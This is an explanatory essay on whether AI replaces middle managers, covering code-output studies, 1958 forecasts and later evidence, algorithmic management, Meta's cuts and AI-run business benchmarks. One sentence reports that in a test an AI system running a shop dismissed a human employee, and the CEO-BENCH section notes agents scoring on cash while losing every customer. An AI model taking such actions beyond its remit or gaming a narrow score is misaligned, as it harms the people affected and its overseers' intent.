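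Writing more code does not necessarily produce more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers' activity after they adopted AI tools with that of similar developers who had not adopted them. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

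The gains shrank at each stage between writing code and people using the software. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% rise in coding led to 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads did not rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, companies would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. At that rate, cheap AI replaces few people as long as each release still needs some human work. However, the estimate describes companies as they were organized during the study. A company that also gives AI the testing and approval removes some of the human work that was holding back its releases. The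 company that He and colleagues studied has begun to do this with code review.

### When help becomes replacement

AI can do most of the work without replacing anyone, so the share of work it does is a less useful sign of replacement than who starts a task, who checks the result, and whether the company refills the post when someone leaves.

If the planner has to ask for each draft order, the AI can produce no more orders than she has time to request. That limit disappears once a falling stock figure triggers the agent directly. Most of the AI use that He and colleagues could trace depended on requests, made by individual developers using tools for their own work. The company's in-house agents arrived only near the end of the study.

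Responsibility for checking an AI agent's work can move from one person to another without anyone's job title changing. Once the agent's orders go directly to the purchasing manager instead of to a planner first, the company has replaced the planner in routine ordering, even if it keeps her on for other work.

AI may reduce employment only as people leave and aren't replaced. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles around it. At Anthropic, junior posts make up a smaller share of technical hiring than before. As Anthropic's customers, the companies interviewed may be ahead of others in using AI and may not want to discuss job cuts with a supplier.

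If three of the distributor's ten planners retire over two years and it hires no one in their place, the group shrinks by 30% with no layoffs to record. The agent could be the reason, but so could falling sales. To find out, one would have to check whether the agent now does the retired planners' tasks, the other seven planners share them, or the company has stopped selling the parts they handled.

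## Predictions since 1958 that computers would eliminate middle managers

People have predicted the end of middle management for almost as long as businesses have had computers. The best-known forecast is *Management in the 1980's*, which Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958. They expected computers to bring decisions back to the top of large companies and leave far fewer managers in the middle. The research firm Gartner made a similar forecast about AI in 2024, but researchers have had decades to check the 1958 forecast.

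Hardly anyone owned a computer when Leavitt and Whisler were writing. *Middle Managers' Expectations of the Future World of Work* (Haas, 1969) puts the number of installed computers at 10 to 15 in 1955 and 28,500 by 1966.

### What Leavitt and Whisler expected

Leavitt and Whisler introduced the term "information technology" for machines that process information quickly, statistical and mathematical methods for making decisions, and programs that simulate higher-order thinking. At the parts distributor, these might be a machine that adds up the day's sales, a formula for the cheapest order size, and a program that judges whether a new supplier is worth the risk.

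In a passage that Haas quotes, they argue that top managers of large companies had delegated decisions reluctantly, because they could no longer keep up with the size and technology of their own firms. They expected executives to depend less on subordinates' experience and judgment once computers brought the information to head office, and probably to take the decisions back. Fama and Jensen later gave a similar explanation, that companies delegate because knowledge is hard to pass on. If passing it on becomes easy, a company has less reason to delegate.

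Leavitt and Whisler compared the change to Taylorism, which had given middle managers control over the workers below them. They predicted that computers would give executives the same kind of control over middle managers. Kimble and McLoughlin's *Computer based Information Systems and Managers' Work* summarizes the forecast as many fewer middle managers, with most of those who remained becoming routine technicians rather than thinkers. According to Cranswick's *Management in the 2040s* (2016), Leavitt and Whisler also predicted that some middle-management jobs would move up into the top group, and that the line between that group and everyone else would become harder to cross.

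Leavitt and Whisler expected the change to reach some managers sooner than others, depending on how easily a job's results could be measured, how strong the economic pressure was, and whether the people in the job would accept it. They therefore expected computers to take over production well before labor relations. Cranswick points out that the article offered no empirical evidence for these predictions. They were still more cautious than Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be technically able to perform every function in an organization within 25 years.

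### Relaying information and interpreting it

The forecast depends on the view that middle managers mostly carry reports up and instructions down. A computer can do that faster and more cheaply, so executives can read the figures themselves and send instructions straight to the front line. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993), a review of 16 studies, compares the resulting company to an hourglass, with some senior managers at the top, many clerks and supervisors at the bottom, and very few people in between. The paper adds that executives have a personal motive for wanting this, because a manager who passes on information can also withhold or slant it.

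Suppose the distributor's 27 middle managers each work 160 hours a month and spend 40% of that time compiling reports and passing on instructions. A computer system that took over this work would free 1,728 hours a month, the equivalent of almost 11 full-time jobs.

Skeptics of the forecast reply that the freed time fills up again, partly because computers produce so much that needs explaining. The distributor's new system tracks every part in every warehouse and flags 4,000 oddities a month, such as a brake pad that sells well in one town and not at all in the next. If a manager needs 20 minutes to explain each one, that adds 1,333 hours of work a month and reduces the saving to 395 hours, or about two and a half jobs. Managers also negotiate, deal with people, and make decisions that can't be reduced to a formula, and they may use any spare time to do more of this. Researchers who take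 this view expect middle managers to make up a larger share of the organization.

Neither argument is conclusive by itself. An executive could decide that most of the 4,000 oddities aren't worth 20 minutes of anyone's time, which would put the 11 jobs at risk again.

### What happened when organizations installed computers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer found seven studies that pointed to fewer middle managers and nine that pointed to more. Only eight of the 16 examined the number of managers directly, four on each side. The rest examined related changes, such as whether decisions had moved up or down the hierarchy, from which Pinsonneault and Kraemer inferred the likely effect on numbers.

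Whisler tested his own forecast with interviews at 19 insurance companies, a natural place to look because insurers mainly process information. According to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, this 1970 study found that computers reduced the number of management levels and moved decisions upward. In *Information Technology and Work Organization*, Crowston and Malone (1987) instead report that the insurers cut clerical staff while the supervisory and managerial ranks stayed about the same, and that Whisler found little evidence of change in the number of levels.

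In an earlier and less ambiguous study, Ida Hoos (1960) interviewed office workers, from top managers to keypunch operators, and found that computers merged middle managers' jobs and substantially reduced their number. Crowston, Malone and Lin (1986) studied computer conferencing during a merger of two divisions that handled pay and benefits. The company removed a level of managers but created specialist posts at the same grade, so total employment hardly changed. Whether the company eliminated middle managers depends on whether they are defined by job title or by salary.

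The broadest evidence for the forecast came from Brynjolfsson, Malone and Gurbaxani (1988), who compared investment in information technology with employment across the American economy from 1975 to 1985. Industries that invested more tended to employ fewer managers and more sales workers. The full effect took up to five years to appear, so a researcher who visited a company a year or two after it installed a computer could easily have missed it. But this is a correlation across industries, and something else may have caused both changes.

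On the other side, Lee (1964) compared staffing before and after a shoe manufacturer computerized its merchandising and production planning. According to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, clerical staff fell by 17% and managerial staff rose by more than 22%. Haas instead reports that both groups shrank and managers became a larger share of the total. The two accounts may cover different parts of the company, but if Haas's is right for the company as a whole, the study is not evidence that computers increase the number of managers.

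The larger surveys give the skeptics firmer support:

- Meyer (1968) examined 254 city, county and state governments and found that automated systems went with more levels of hierarchy, especially in the middle.
- Blau and colleagues (1976) found more levels and more managers in computerized firms among 110 New Jersey manufacturers.
- Pfeffer and Leblebici (1977) found more levels and more departments in computerized firms among 38 small manufacturers.

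Klatzky (1970) studied 53 state employment agencies and proposed an explanation she called the "cascade effect". When a computer takes over routine tasks at the bottom, the supervisors there have spare time. Their superiors notice and hand down some duties, which frees the superiors to take on work from the level above, and so on to the top. At the distributor, the computer would work out order sizes, the purchasing manager would give the planner the job of comparing suppliers, and the head of operations would give the purchasing manager part of the stock budget. George (1986) found a similar pattern in 224 city governments but thought junior managers had taken decisions from their superiors to gain authority. In both accounts, middle managers end up with more to do, though their number doesn't necessarily grow.

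A company can also become more top-heavy without hiring managers. Crowston and Malone explain that early computers mostly did production work, such as printing account statements, rather than coordination. The computers replaced clerks but not managers, so the ratio of managers to clerks rose.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought that the studies showing an increase in middle managers were stronger, because they were more systematic and covered more kinds of organization, but drew no firm conclusion. Only one of the studies supporting the forecast had defined "middle manager", and the studies against it were also vague about the term. Their caution seems right, because there were four direct studies on each side and one on each side is open to dispute.

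### Who controls the computers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer proposed that both groups of studies could be correct, because the effect depends on who controls computing and who makes the organization's other decisions. Executives who control computing tend to use it to replace middle managers, which saves money and gives them information that nobody below has filtered. Middle managers who control it use it to take on more staff and more decisions, since their pay and status depend on the size of the unit they run. If executives make the other decisions, middle managers are left with routine work that a computer can do, but much less of their work can be automated if they make those decisions themselves.

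| | Executives control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| **Executives make most other decisions** | Clear fall in middle managers | Small rise |
| **Middle managers make most other decisions** | Small fall, perhaps only relative to the size of the firm | Clear rise |

The New Jersey manufacturers fit this theory well, since decisions moved to wherever the computer was, whether down to the plant or up to head office. But Pinsonneault and Kraemer used this result in developing their theory, so it isn't an independent test. Robey's 1981 study of eight organizations in five countries also fits, since most of the systems he examined left the formal structure unchanged and reinforced the existing distribution of authority. The economy-wide figures can't test the theory because they don't record who controlled the computers in each firm.

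Pinsonneault and Kraemer therefore added a case of their own, a natural gas distributor they call Energy Inc. It had seven levels of hierarchy, and its vice presidents had to approve every major decision, including those about computers. The researchers chose it because their theory predicted the strongest effect in such a company. They held 15 interviews and studied documents covering 1984 to 1991.

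The number of middle managers fell from 173 in 1988 to 155 in 1991, while total employment rose from 1,318 to 1,397. The company went from one middle manager for every 7.6 employees to one for every nine. In its gas appliances section, the company installed a system that gave the head of operations direct access to manufacturing data that the section's middle managers had been handling, and two years later it laid those managers off.

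This is the mechanism that Leavitt and Whisler described, but outside pressure triggered it. Most of the computer systems were running before 1986, when the company still had over 95% of its market, but its executives had not used them to cut managers. Then the government deregulated the industry, competitors arrived, and profits fell. Pinsonneault and Kraemer conclude that executives rarely use computers to remove managers until outside pressure makes them want to. Their table does not include that pressure, and the one company, which they chose for its centralization, provides no evidence about the other three cells.

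### From the management boom to delayering

By the mid-1960s Leavitt was checking his own forecast. In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, he and Klahr acknowledged that middle line managers "have not been swept away", but remarked that it was not yet 1986. Information was moving to central stores, but it was less clear that decisions were also being centralized. Some firms used the central store to make decisions at the top, while others let people at every level consult it so that they could make as many decisions as before, or more.

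Leavitt had also changed his emphasis. In *The Manager of Tomorrow* (1963), he expected line managers to become more analytical, make bigger decisions, and find out sooner whether they had been right. This is hard to reconcile with the 1958 prediction that managers would become routine technicians.

Peter Drucker, probably the most widely read management writer of the time, wrote in the 1970s that few predictions had proved wrong so quickly or so completely. He said middle management had started to boom just as everyone was announcing its disappearance, and had then grown for 20 years faster than any other group in the workforce of developed countries.

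Computers may have reduced the need for middle managers even during a boom in their numbers, because companies were growing too. Haas mentions a 1966 report on firms such as Metropolitan Life and Gulf Oil, where sales had risen by as much as 75% since the first computer was installed while the number of middle managers stayed about the same. Without computers, those firms might have hired many more managers. Under Drucker's argument, the forecast would still count as a failure in such a case, because the number of managers had not changed.

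In 1988 Drucker made a forecast close to the one he had dismissed. According to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, he expected the number of middle managers to fall by more than 60%, for much the same reasons as Leavitt and Whisler. The news seemed to support him. That year *Business Week* published an estimate that information technology had already eliminated about two million American middle-management jobs, almost a third of the total. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a later study, notes that nearly all of the 1,000 largest American companies claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s.

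American companies also faced recession and foreign competition. Pinsonneault and Kraemer think these pressures probably made companies want to cut managers, while computers made the cuts practical. Cranswick puts more weight on finance. He argues that the 1958 forecast turned out broadly right, though partly for reasons its authors never considered. One was the peak in American bond yields in 1981, which he thinks was instrumental in the removal of middle managers.

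The best records of the period describe the top of the organization chart. Rajan and Wulf (2006) found, from a survey of about 300 large American firms covering 1986 to 1999, that the firms were flattening. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012), in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive had doubled since the mid-1980s. Most of the added managers were functional managers, who run an activity such as marketing or research for the whole company, rather than general managers, who run a business unit. These findings support the prediction that some managers would move up into the top group. They also suggest closer coordination from headquarters, as Leavitt and Whisler expected, although a chief executive with twice as many direct reports may have less time to supervise each one.

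Economists still disagree about whether whole companies became flatter. Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, argues that the data show no general trend toward smaller and flatter firms. He also argues that information technology makes it cheaper both to manage work inside a company and to buy it from outside, so its net effect could be to make companies larger or smaller, and flatter or more hierarchical.

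Official statistics can't settle the question, because even the American census data that match employees to their employers leave out each person's role and rank, according to Ewens and Giroud (2025). Their paper, *Corporate Hierarchy*, instead infers the ranks of jobs from online résumés. If people in a firm often move from job A to job B and rarely back, B probably ranks higher. If people move in both directions, the two jobs probably belong to the same level. Applied to more than 3,100 listed American companies from 2016 to 2023, this method gives an average of ten levels, in the shape of a pyramid. Hierarchies became somewhat flatter over those years, but the typical large company did not have the hourglass shape forecast 60 years earlier.

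The same data show why counts of managers are a poor test of technology's effect. Pharmaceutical companies added levels after the Covid-19 pandemic, which had sharply raised demand for their products. In the economic models that Ewens and Giroud use, growth in demand adds levels and easier access to information removes them. A growing company that installs computers could therefore add or lose levels.

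### Why most middle managers stayed

Leavitt and Whisler correctly predicted that computers would take over routine decisions such as stock control, and that this would eventually help executives to remove some managers. Their timing was also fairly accurate. They were writing about the 1980s, and most of the visible cuts came in that decade and later, although middle management grew for two decades first. Their prediction that the remaining managers would become routine technicians was less accurate. When Millman and Hartwick (1987) surveyed 75 middle managers in 14 organizations, the managers thought that office automation had made their work more demanding, interesting and important. This is the opposite of what the forecast implied, although people may exaggerate the importance of their own jobs.

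So many middle managers stayed partly because executives relied on them for information instead of using the computers themselves. Kimble and McLoughlin studied eight British companies with integrated information systems and interviewed 65 managers. Senior managers often said that the systems could remove layers of middle management, but many of them rarely touched a terminal and had middle managers prepare paper summaries. Some thought of a keyboard as secretarial equipment. One manager saw no point in paying people high salaries to sit and type when he could pick up the telephone.

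The systems also shifted power among middle managers. At one company, a retail chain, the buyers were heroes, famous for good deals. A new stock system showed that many of those deals had filled the warehouses with unsold goods that the company later had to discount. At about the same time, store managers, whom one person described as "someone to open and shut the store", received budgets and more responsibility. Both groups remained, but the buyers had lost some of their authority to colleagues with much lower status.

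The deeper reason is that the computers of the time could relay information but not interpret it. Leavitt and Whisler used "information technology" to mean fast computers, mathematical methods, and programs that simulate higher-order thinking. Companies had the first two, but the programs, which the forecast depended on most, were still mostly in universities when Klahr and Leavitt wrote.

AI agents can now do some of this interpreting. At the distributor, an agent could investigate the 4,000 oddities by reading the supplier's emails or checking whether a new garage had opened nearby. Suppose it explains 90% of them and a manager spends five minutes checking each explanation. The managers would then spend 300 hours a month on checking and 133 on the 400 cases the agent could not explain. The saving from the new system would rise from 395 hours to almost 1,300, or about eight jobs. Executives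 can also ask an agent questions in ordinary language, as they once asked a middle manager over the telephone, so they would not need to type commands or read tables.

Agents can also do some of the coordination. Klahr and Leavitt compared managers to what programmers then called an executive program, which starts and stops other programs, checks their work for errors, and divides the computer's time among them. They thought such programs could replace a hierarchy of clerks and supervisors for a well-defined task like payroll. An agent that assigns work to other agents does a similar job, but it can follow much vaguer instructions, so more of a middle manager's work could be automated.

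Better machines do not remove the conflict of interest that Pinsonneault and Kraemer described. If the purchasing manager chooses and configures her own agents, she can still use them to take on more decisions and make herself harder to replace. In the 1970s she would also have hired people, some of them managers, to handle the extra work. Now she could give that work to more agents, so her department could gain influence without adding staff.

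## What AI is doing to middle management now

Middle managers relay information, assign and monitor work, and appraise the people who do it. Many companies now use software, some of it AI, for these tasks. Middle managers also coach people, settle their conflicts, and answer for the results, and humans still do most of that. Many companies have also cut managers, but it is much less clear that AI is the reason.

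### What software does in each part of the job

AI agents are well suited to relaying information, because they can read a team's messages and records and summarize them for anyone who asks. The head of a training company quoted in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) estimates that a mid-level manager can spend a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync, and thinks software can now do this.

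Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* illustrates the saving with a company's monthly accounts. Before AI, a finance manager spends about two days a month compiling the executives' report. With AI, she spends less than half a day and moves on to coaching and unusual cases, so the team keeps all its staff. If the parts distributor's 27 middle managers each saved a day and a half a month, together they would save about 40 working days, or roughly two full-time jobs.

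The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes the best evidence on assigning, monitoring and appraising work, a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 kinds of tool, from software that allocates shifts to software that penalizes poor work. The table gives the share of managers whose firms had tools of each type.

| | Instructing workers | Monitoring them | Evaluating them |
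|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The OECD attributes the high American rates to a broad definition. Tools counted even if they did not use AI, so a program that only records working hours would qualify.

Firms were more cautious about tools that could seriously affect a worker. Across the six countries, 23% of firms had software for rewarding good work, but only 14% had it for penalizing poor work. According to Deloitte, the EU's AI Act treats performance evaluation as a high-risk use of AI that calls for human oversight. In one test, an AI system running a shop dismissed a human employee, which goes well beyond what most of these tools do.

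Coaching is harder to hand over to AI because employees care who does it. Fortune (2025) reports that employees think less of a manager the more they believe she uses AI to recognize their work or give them constructive feedback. An agent could write better feedback than a busy manager and still have less effect, if part of the feedback's value is that she took the time to write it.

Software may even have made settling conflicts a larger part of the job. In the OECD survey, 32% of managers said the tools had increased the need for social skills such as conflict resolution and empathy. A warehouse worker who thinks the scheduling program always gives her the worst shifts will probably complain to a person.

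That person also has to answer for the schedule, even if she didn't write it and can't explain it. Among managers using the tools, 28% reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions, the most common problem, and 27% reported being unable to follow the software's logic. Where the law or safety requires a separate approval, Deloitte recommends that AI prepare the work and a person approve it. This keeps the separation that Fama and Jensen described between proposing a decision and approving it.

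Managers are also becoming responsible for supervising AI agents, and few feel ready. CMI (2026), a British professional body for managers, found that only 10% of managers felt very confident using AI agents and 12% leading teams that work with AI.

### Ride-hailing, delivery and warehouses

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of what human managers used to do. Its longest-running large-scale use is in ride-hailing, where software does much of the supervisor's job. An app such as Uber's offers the driver a trip, sets the fare and tracks the car. Passengers rate the driver, and the company can close a driver's account if the rating falls too low. Delivery apps direct couriers in much the same way. In many warehouses, handheld scanners direct workers to the next shelf and record how long they take, and a supervisor may warn those who fall behind the expected rate.

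People handle problems the software can't settle, such as an accident or a dispute over an unfair rating. A 2024 EU law on platform work also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member countries had until December 2, 2026 to adopt it into national law.

These systems can direct thousands of workers with few managers because the tasks are short, similar and easy to measure. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to reach jobs with measurable results first. The distributor could direct its delivery drivers this way, but it would have more trouble directing the purchasing manager's staff, whose best work might be a phone call that prevents a shortage.

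Workers seem to be worse off under algorithmic control. In a survey of Swedish warehouse workers, those under more of it reported less autonomy, less trust and heavier workloads. FEPS, a European policy foundation, describes the survey as the first large-scale quantitative analysis of its kind. The finding is a correlation, and the warehouses with the most software may also be the busiest.

Software of this kind has spread well beyond drivers and warehouse staff. In a national survey by the American research organization Equitable Growth (2024), most workers reported some form of electronic monitoring, and many reported automated assignment of tasks or schedules. Workers at all income levels reported these practices, and non-White workers reported them more often.

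### How many managers companies have cut

Korn Ferry's *Workforce 2025* (2025), a consulting firm's survey of 15,000 workers worldwide, found that 41% had seen their organization cut management layers. The American figure was 44%. The next survey, of more than 16,000 people in 11 countries, found that 42% of organizations had cut management roles in the past year (Korn Ferry, 2026). Because the respondents are employees, one large company's cuts can account for many of the answers. The figures also don't show how deep the cuts were, since a company that removed one layer in one department counts as much as a company that dismissed half its managers.

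The span of control, or the number of people who report to each manager, is a better guide to an organization's depth. Gallup found that the average span for American managers rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025 (Zillman, 2026, *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss*). If the number of staff stayed the same, that would mean about 10% fewer managers in a year. Much of the rise came from a small group of very flat organizations, as the share of teams with 25 or more people grew by two percentage points.

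Many leaders expect more cuts. In October 2026 the Conference Board, a business research group, published a survey of 775 leaders in several countries. *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 38% expected AI adoption to bring fewer middle managers and 36% expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders, but only 4% expected cuts among top executives. The respondents may find it easier to imagine AI replacing other people than themselves. But in Korn Ferry's *Workforce 2026* (2026), 55% of first-level managers in the United States expected AI or other technology to replace their own role within three years, compared with 30% of employees who manage nobody.

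Reports on named companies rarely give the number of managers who left. Allwork.Space's *AI Is Fundamentally Changing The Future Of Management, Say Corporate Leaders* (2025) reports that Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey were removing management layers by the end of 2025. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20% of its workforce in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the vast majority of those who left were "measurers". Goldman explains that Prince's term included finance, legal and auditing staff as well as middle managers.

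### Gartner's forecast for 2026

In October 2024, Gartner predicted that through 2026, 20% of organizations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle management positions, as Rediff's *20% of organizations will use AI by 2026* (2024) reported. Gartner reasoned that AI would take on more tasks, make lower-level workers more efficient, and let senior leaders rely on agents for monitoring and reporting, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

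With less than a month of 2026 left, Gartner's forecast has almost certainly failed. None of the surveys above measures exactly what it predicted, but a company that removed half its middle managers would roughly double the number of people reporting to each remaining manager. If a fifth of organizations had been doing this, Gallup would probably have found a much larger increase in very big teams by 2025 than two percentage points.

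Companies' use of AI also fell well short of what the forecast required. The Conference Board surveyed more than 250 human resources leaders, and TechIntelPro reports that 60% of their organizations were experimenting with AI but had not deployed it at scale, and that just 6% named AI as a primary reason for layoffs. A company could shed managers without layoffs by not replacing those who leave, but it would struggle to lose half of them that way in two years. Gartner was right about the direction, since many companies did cut managers, but they were already doing so when it made the forecast.

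### Meta cuts managers and then asks for some back

Meta began removing managers before it had AI agents to replace them. Fortune (2023) reported that the company was asking many managers and directors to leave or become individual contributors, who do work such as coding and supervise nobody. Meta called this a "flattening".

In January 2026, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior team drew up a much more ambitious plan called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Under the plan, agents would take over daily work done by thousands of employees, and smaller groups of highly skilled staff would supervise the agents. Meta considered shrinking many teams by up to 60%, with one wave of changes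 in May and another in November.

Meta also tried to run teams with very few managers. In March, news emerged that a new division, Applied AI, would have 50 employees for each manager, twice what experts usually consider the limit. André Spicer, a professor of organizational behavior, told Zillman that it would "end in tragedy". He expected inexperienced staff to get too little attention, managers to burn out, and the loudest people to take up most of the managers' time.

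On the night of May 19, Zuckerberg called off planning for a November wave of layoffs. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its staff and disproportionately managers, according to Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*. The company also dropped plans to fill 6,000 open positions and moved about 7,000 people into Applied AI. In July, 26 employees sued, alleging that Meta's use of AI systems and activity-monitoring data singled out workers on medical, parental or family leave.

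The Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes an overhaul that unraveled after employees rebelled and the technology disappointed. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Meta's own data showed that agents produced far more code but few additional features. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between writing software and releasing it.

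Employees in Meta's Applied AI division were particularly unhappy. The company had assigned them there instead of recruiting them, and many were writing coding puzzles and other training material for AI models. Tech Brew's *Meta's move-fast-and-break-morale era* reports that Meta's chief technology officer admitted to an "atrocious job" of introducing the changes, and that the company proposed to limit managers to about 20 direct reports instead of 50. With all 7,000 people in teams of the maximum size, the division would need 350 managers instead of 140.

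In September, Meta began asking individual contributors in Applied AI whether they would like to become managers again. Tronco attributes this to a *Business Insider* report that cited four unnamed people. The move was voluntary and limited to one division, so Meta has reversed only a small part of its cuts. A limit of 20 people per manager is still well above the American average of 12. The episode is good evidence that 50 was too many for reluctant staff in a new division, but a settled team of volunteers might cope with a wider span.

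### Is AI the cause?

AI is one of several plausible reasons for cutting managers. A company may cut them because agents do their work or because it needs the money to build data centers. Meta's cuts, for example, were partly meant to free resources for AI development. A company can therefore truthfully blame AI for layoffs even if no agent has replaced anyone. The possible causes would lead to different patterns of cuts.

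| Possible cause | Where the cuts should be deepest | What should happen afterward |
|---|---|---|
| AI does managers' work | Departments where agents handle reporting and scheduling | The remaining managers cope without longer hours |
| AI is expensive | Companies that spend heavily on AI, whether or not their managers use it | Cuts ease when the spending does |
| High interest rates | Companies that depend on borrowing | Hiring recovers when rates fall |
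| Earlier over-hiring | Companies that grew fastest during the pandemic | Cuts stop once the excess staff have gone |
| Fashion | Companies whose rivals or advisers favor flat structures | Managers gradually return |

The timing suggests that AI was not the original cause of the cuts to middle management. Middle managers made up a third of all layoffs in 2023, according to an analysis cited in CNBC's *Middle Managers Are Getting Laid Off*. Firstup's *Vanishing Middle Management & the Communication Gaps They Leave Behind* reports that American employers advertised 42% fewer middle-management jobs at the end of 2024 than at the start of 2022. That figure probably exaggerates the trend, because early 2022 was a hiring boom and Firstup sells communication software to companies that have lost managers. Still, most of this happened before AI agents could do much of a manager's work. The average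 team size in Gallup's data has risen by nearly 50% since 2013, and neither AI agents nor the interest-rate rises of 2022 can explain growth over so long a period.

Agents improved greatly between Korn Ferry's two surveys, but the share reporting management cuts rose only from 41% to 42%. If AI were the main cause of the cuts, one would expect a larger increase, although the surveys covered different countries. The 2026 survey also doesn't suggest that agents have taken over the work of the managers who were cut, since 55% of the remaining managers described themselves as exhausted.

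Earlier cases give some support to the idea that companies cut managers because it is fashionable. The shoe retailer Zappos abolished managers and job titles in 2015 and later brought managers back. Spicer also told Zillman that the delayering of the 1980s and 1990s reversed as companies became more complex. But a company may also bring managers back because it made an honest mistake about how much they did.

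The causes can also work together. Executives at the gas distributor Energy Inc. used computers to cut managers only once profits fell, and AI could likewise make cuts practical for companies that want to save money for other reasons. In that case, asking executives for the primary reason for cuts, as the Conference Board did, would understate AI's effect.

A convincing study would track the ratio of managers to staff at many companies before and after they gave reporting and scheduling to AI agents. It would compare them with companies that had not done so but had similar debts, pandemic hiring and spending on AI. None of the surveys above has this design. Researchers could count managers using Ewens and Giroud's method of reconstructing hierarchies from online résumés, but the pair's data end in 2023, and researchers would also need records of how each company used AI.

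Data based on job titles could miss some management work. Spicer observes that very large teams tend to form makeshift hierarchies, and Deloitte warns that companies end up with unofficial approvals when they cut management layers carelessly. An engineer who spends half her week settling disputes among 49 colleagues would still appear in the data as an individual contributor.

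## Tests in which AI runs a whole business

Several research groups have put AI agents in charge of entire businesses, some simulated and some real. These tests are the most direct evidence on the fourth step, in which AI replaces executives. The best agents now make money in simulations, but most of the real businesses have lost money, and people still did some of the work.

### A simulated start-up

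*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested 16 AI models as chief executive of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. Each model starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 simulated days. The simulation ends early if the cash falls below zero. The model has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also search a company database of 19 tables.

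The simulation has 26 groups of customers with different tastes and budgets. A customer subscribes if the product is good enough for its price, but the agent never sees what anyone considers good enough and has to work it out from sales, cancellations and complaints posted on a simulated social network.

To calculate new business from a group, the simulation multiplies the number of prospects that advertising and existing customers would bring in by the company's reputation in that group and by factors for market saturation, the season, surges in demand and social media. In an invented example, advertising would bring in 100 prospects a day, but a poor reputation and a nearly saturated market each halve the number, leaving 25. The company could reach 50 by doubling its advertising or by repairing its reputation, and the agent has to find out which is cheaper.

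The effects of a decision also arrive late. Research takes days or weeks, customers pay on billing cycles, and unhappy customers may cancel long after the mistake that annoyed them. When NovaMind improves its product, competitors respond, which raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement. A ten-point gain in quality therefore gives NovaMind a lead of only five to eight points. Competitors catch up more slowly if the improvement suits one particular group of customers.

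Each model had three attempts. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Who ran the company | Bankruptcies in three runs | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $0.4 million |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | $0 |
| Simple rule-based program | (best version only) | $15.8 million |

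Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with, and none of them matched a program that used no language model. The program kept its prices fixed, concentrated advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusted computing capacity to recent use.

The comparison slightly favors the program. Chen and colleagues tried different settings for it in the simulation and reported the best one, while an agent begins each run knowing nothing about the market. A real chief executive couldn't try out the first 500 days in advance either. Still, the program shows that a steady, dull plan would have made more money than any plan the agents came up with.

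The best-run figures also don't show how risky the businesses were. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three runs. Its average is still about $3.8 million if those runs count as zero, which might satisfy an investor with shares in 100 such companies. Qwen lost nearly two-thirds of its money but never went bankrupt, so someone who owned only one company would probably prefer Qwen to run it.

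Because only cash counted, an agent could also score well while losing all its customers. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had no customers left midway through the simulation and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the end. It also kept revising its plan and spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20.

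The software a model runs in also affects its score. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse inside their makers' programming tools, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. A low score can therefore reflect a poor setup rather than a poor model. The models tested are no longer their makers' newest.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* is a narrower simulation from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. The agent has $500 and a year to make money from one vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge the agent or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds.

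In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the table with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. All three averaged more than 20 times their starting money. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's average. It based that estimate on assumptions about prices and sales, because nobody played through the full year. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would reach $63,000 in almost five years.

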